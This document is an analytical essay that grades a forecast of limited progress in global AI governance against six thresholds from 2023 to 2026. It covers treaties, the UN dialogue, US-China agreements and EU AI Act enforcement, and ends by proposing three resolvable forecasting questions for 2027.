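| Threshold | October 2023 to October 2024 | October 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to December 2026 |
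|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treaty opened for signature | **Yes.** The Council of Europe opened its AI convention on 5 September 2024 | **No.** Seven more countries signed the convention, the last on 2 September 2025, but no new treaty opened | **No (disputed).** 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026 |
| 2. Treaty in force | **No.** Nobody had ratified the convention by 10 October 2024 | **No.** Still nobody had ratified it by 10 October 2025 | **No.** The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but it needs five ratifications |
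| 3. UN body has met | **No.** Governments only promised a dialogue on AI, in September 2024 | **No.** The UN launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, before its first session | **Yes.** The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 |
| 4. US-China duties | **No.** Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but it contains only general aims | **No (disputed).** In November 2024 both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | **No (disputed).** On 26 September 2026 both announced a channel for AI incidents, without rules for using it |
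| 5. Enforceable law | **No.** The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a year before its duties on models began | **No (disputed).** Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | **Yes.** The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026 |
| 6. Checks across borders | **No.** The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 let companies judge themselves | **No.** Safety institutes tested AI agents together in July 2025, but did not check whether anyone had followed a rule | **No (disputed).** The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 |

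If every disputed cell counts as No, governments crossed one threshold in the first period, none in the second and two in the third. If every disputed cell counts as Yes, the totals are one, two and five. The first period has no disputed cells, so its verdict depends only on the threshold the grader chooses. The forecast was wrong under the first threshold and right under the other five.

### The treaty inside the original year

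The Council of Europe adopted its convention four days before the companies made their pledges in Seoul, and nine countries and the EU signed it that September. Five weeks later, Benaich and Chalmers graded the forecast a "Hit". That grade is correct only if one discounts the treaty, which nobody had ratified at the time.

There is a reasonable case for discounting the convention, because an unratified treaty creates almost no legal duties. The opening ceremony did not start a rush of ratifications, and new signatures slowed. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the convention gained ten signatories in the first period, seven in the second and four in the third (up to late October 2026).

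The convention is harder to dismiss as too regional. Its September 2024 signatures covered 36 countries, or 19% of UN members, counting all 27 EU members. On the same count, the Bletchley Declaration covered 49 countries (25%) and the Seoul Declaration covered 34 (18%). Benaich and Chalmers treated both declarations as part of global governance. The United States also signed the convention, so the signatories had at least 75% of the computing power in the supercomputer estimates.

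The best defence of the grade is that Benaich predicted limited progress, not none. A binding treaty with ten signatories and no ratifications fits that description, so the convention could even count as evidence for the forecast. But Benaich and Chalmers gave a different reason. They wrote that the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul remained voluntary, which was true but did not address a treaty that governments had negotiated elsewhere. Anyone defending the grade would also have to say how many ratifications would have made the progress more than limited. Without a number, the same defence could have been used if five small countries had ratified the convention and brought it into force.

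Grading this forecast "partial" doesn't fit the State of AI Report's rules, which require a partial to fail a specific condition, because the forecast had none. If Benaich and Chalmers had marked it a miss, the hit rate on the report's scorecard would fall only from 48% to 46%. The score for the six policy forecasts up to 2024, with half credit for partials, would fall from 67% to 50%.

### Where reasonable graders would differ

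The incident channel between the United States and China is the hardest case. The best argument for Yes is that both governments published the agreement in nearly the same terms. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the two countries had established a dialogue on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish the channel. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same three points in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). The promise is also more specific than the aims in the Bletchley Declaration, because an official can check whether a channel exists.

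The argument for No is that the only commitment with a date was to hold more talks. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, points out that the fact sheet gave no date for the channel to start operating. Neither government had said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would have to share. More than six weeks later, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but neither government had promised to do so.

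The two countries' experience with military hotlines also suggests that rules for using a channel matter. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the governments agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made only limited use of it. "No" is the better grade because a "specific" agreement should at least make clear to an official who learns of an incident whether a call is required.

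The November understanding on military AI does not change this grade, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account was also vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This records Xi's proposal but does not show that Trump accepted a duty. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news story, adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

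The nuclear understanding of November 2024 is more specific than anything the two countries agreed in 2026, because it concerns one named decision. A grader could reasonably give the second period a Yes for it. The case against a Yes is that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a principle without signing a text or promising to do anything, and the principle probably required no change from either country.

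The EU's AI Act raises a different problem in the second period, because companies had legal duties before the Commission could punish violations. The argument for "Yes" is that companies knew fines were a year away and had every reason to prepare, and many of the leading developers signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. But the threshold requires duties that a regulator *can* enforce, and in October 2025 the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Many companies had also not published the training summary that the law required. Benaich and his colleagues seem to have viewed these months similarly. In 2024 they forecast that early implementation of the act would be softer than anticipated, and the State of AI Report scorecard marks this "Partial" because the Commission was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code. "No" follows more closely from the wording, but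 the threshold is flawed because it treats a law with a fixed date for fines the same as no law at all.

In the third period, the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization tests what "a binding treaty on AI" means. It seems to be a treaty in form, and Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that the foreign minister signed it for the government and that it creates an independent intergovernmental organisation. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the first signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about 20% of the UN's membership. China's legislature had also approved the agreement,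 and Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news site, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying China was the first to do so.

A literal grader should therefore say Yes. The case for No is that the threshold is meant to separate rules for AI from promises about AI, and the members' known commitment is to run an organisation. The spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. If enough members ratify the agreement, it could enter into force before the Council of Europe's convention. A literal grader would then have to say that governments had crossed the second threshold too, even though the agreement might not limit any use of AI.

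The remaining disputed cell, on checks across borders, is easier to settle. The AI Office now has real power over foreign developers because it can demand documents from American companies, but it still depends heavily on what those companies report. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord will not improve this grade unless they are independent and publish their findings. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news story on the 3 December meeting, reports that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their internal safeguards, which suggests that adequate standards did not yet exist.

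### Why the argument is about "limited"

In the original year, the disagreement is mostly about the word "limited". Supporters and critics of the grade can agree that the convention goes beyond voluntary commitments, because it would bind a state that ratified it, and that finishing the text was progress of some kind. They dispute whether a binding text with no parties is a small step or a large one, and Benaich gave no criterion for deciding.

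The definition of "global" could also change the verdict. If an agreement had to include a majority of UN members, the convention would not count, and the forecast would be right even under the first threshold. But that rule would also exclude Bletchley and Seoul, the two summits that Benaich and Chalmers used to grade the forecast.

The word "global" matters more in the third period. The AI Act is the strongest evidence that governments have gone beyond voluntary commitments, but a grader has to ignore it if regional law doesn't count. The Global Dialogue is the other clear Yes, and its participants cannot negotiate rules. A grader who requires both a global agreement and a binding duty could therefore still call progress limited in December 2026, even though governments had crossed two thresholds.

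### Three questions for the year to December 2027

The forecast can become three questions, about binding rules, duties between the two leading AI powers, and outside checks.

| | Treaty | United States and China | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A treaty whose main subject is AI, and which sets rules for developing or using it, is in force | Both governments publish a commitment to take the same named action on AI, by a stated date or whenever a stated event occurs | A public authority or international body publishes a finding on whether a frontier developer based outside its territory followed a safety rule, using evidence that the company had not made public |
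| Source | The official treaty register | The websites of the White House or State Department and of China's foreign ministry | The website of the authority or body |
| Deadline | 5 December 2027 | 5 December 2027 | 5 December 2027 |
| Edge cases | A treaty that only founds an organisation does not count. A vote in parliament does not count until the state has deposited its ratification. If a waiting period is still running, the answer is No | Promises to hold talks and spoken remarks do not count. Separate statements count if both contain the duty. Texts from before 6 December 2026 do not count | Opening a case or requesting documents does not count, nor does a report by an auditor the company hired. A finding counts even if the company appeals. Copyright rules are not safety rules |

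For the third question, "frontier developer" means any of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, any legal successor to one of them, DeepSeek, or Alibaba. A fixed list is cruder than a definition based on capability, but it prevents arguments about which models were at the frontier.

For example, the answer to the second question would be Yes if the United States and China published an agreement to report any attack by an AI agent on the other's hospitals within 24 hours, but No if they agreed only to "strengthen communication" about such attacks. Their armed forces held a first working group on crisis communications on 2 and 3 November 2026, and a memorandum from those talks would count only if it contained a specific duty concerning AI. The answer to the third question would be Yes if the Commission ruled that OpenAI had assessed its risks inadequately, even without a fine.

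The forecaster also has to say how many events would make progress more than limited. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for the treaty, 10% for the United States and China, and 15% for the outside check. The treaty figure is the estimate for the Council of Europe's convention, and the other two are rougher guesses. The American and Chinese governments have so far avoided details, and the Commission would have to finish a case within about a year.

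If the three events are independent, the chance that at least two happen is about 6%. A forecaster who required two events to count progress as more than limited could therefore predict limited progress with 94% confidence, which is hardly more informative than the original forecast. The chance of at least one is about 39% (1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.388), so the rule should require only one. The events are probably not fully independent, because a serious AI accident could make all three more likely at once. The true chance of at least one may therefore be somewhat lower for the same three probabilities. With one event as the rule, the forecast would be: "There is a 61% chance that none of these three events will happen by 5 December 2027."
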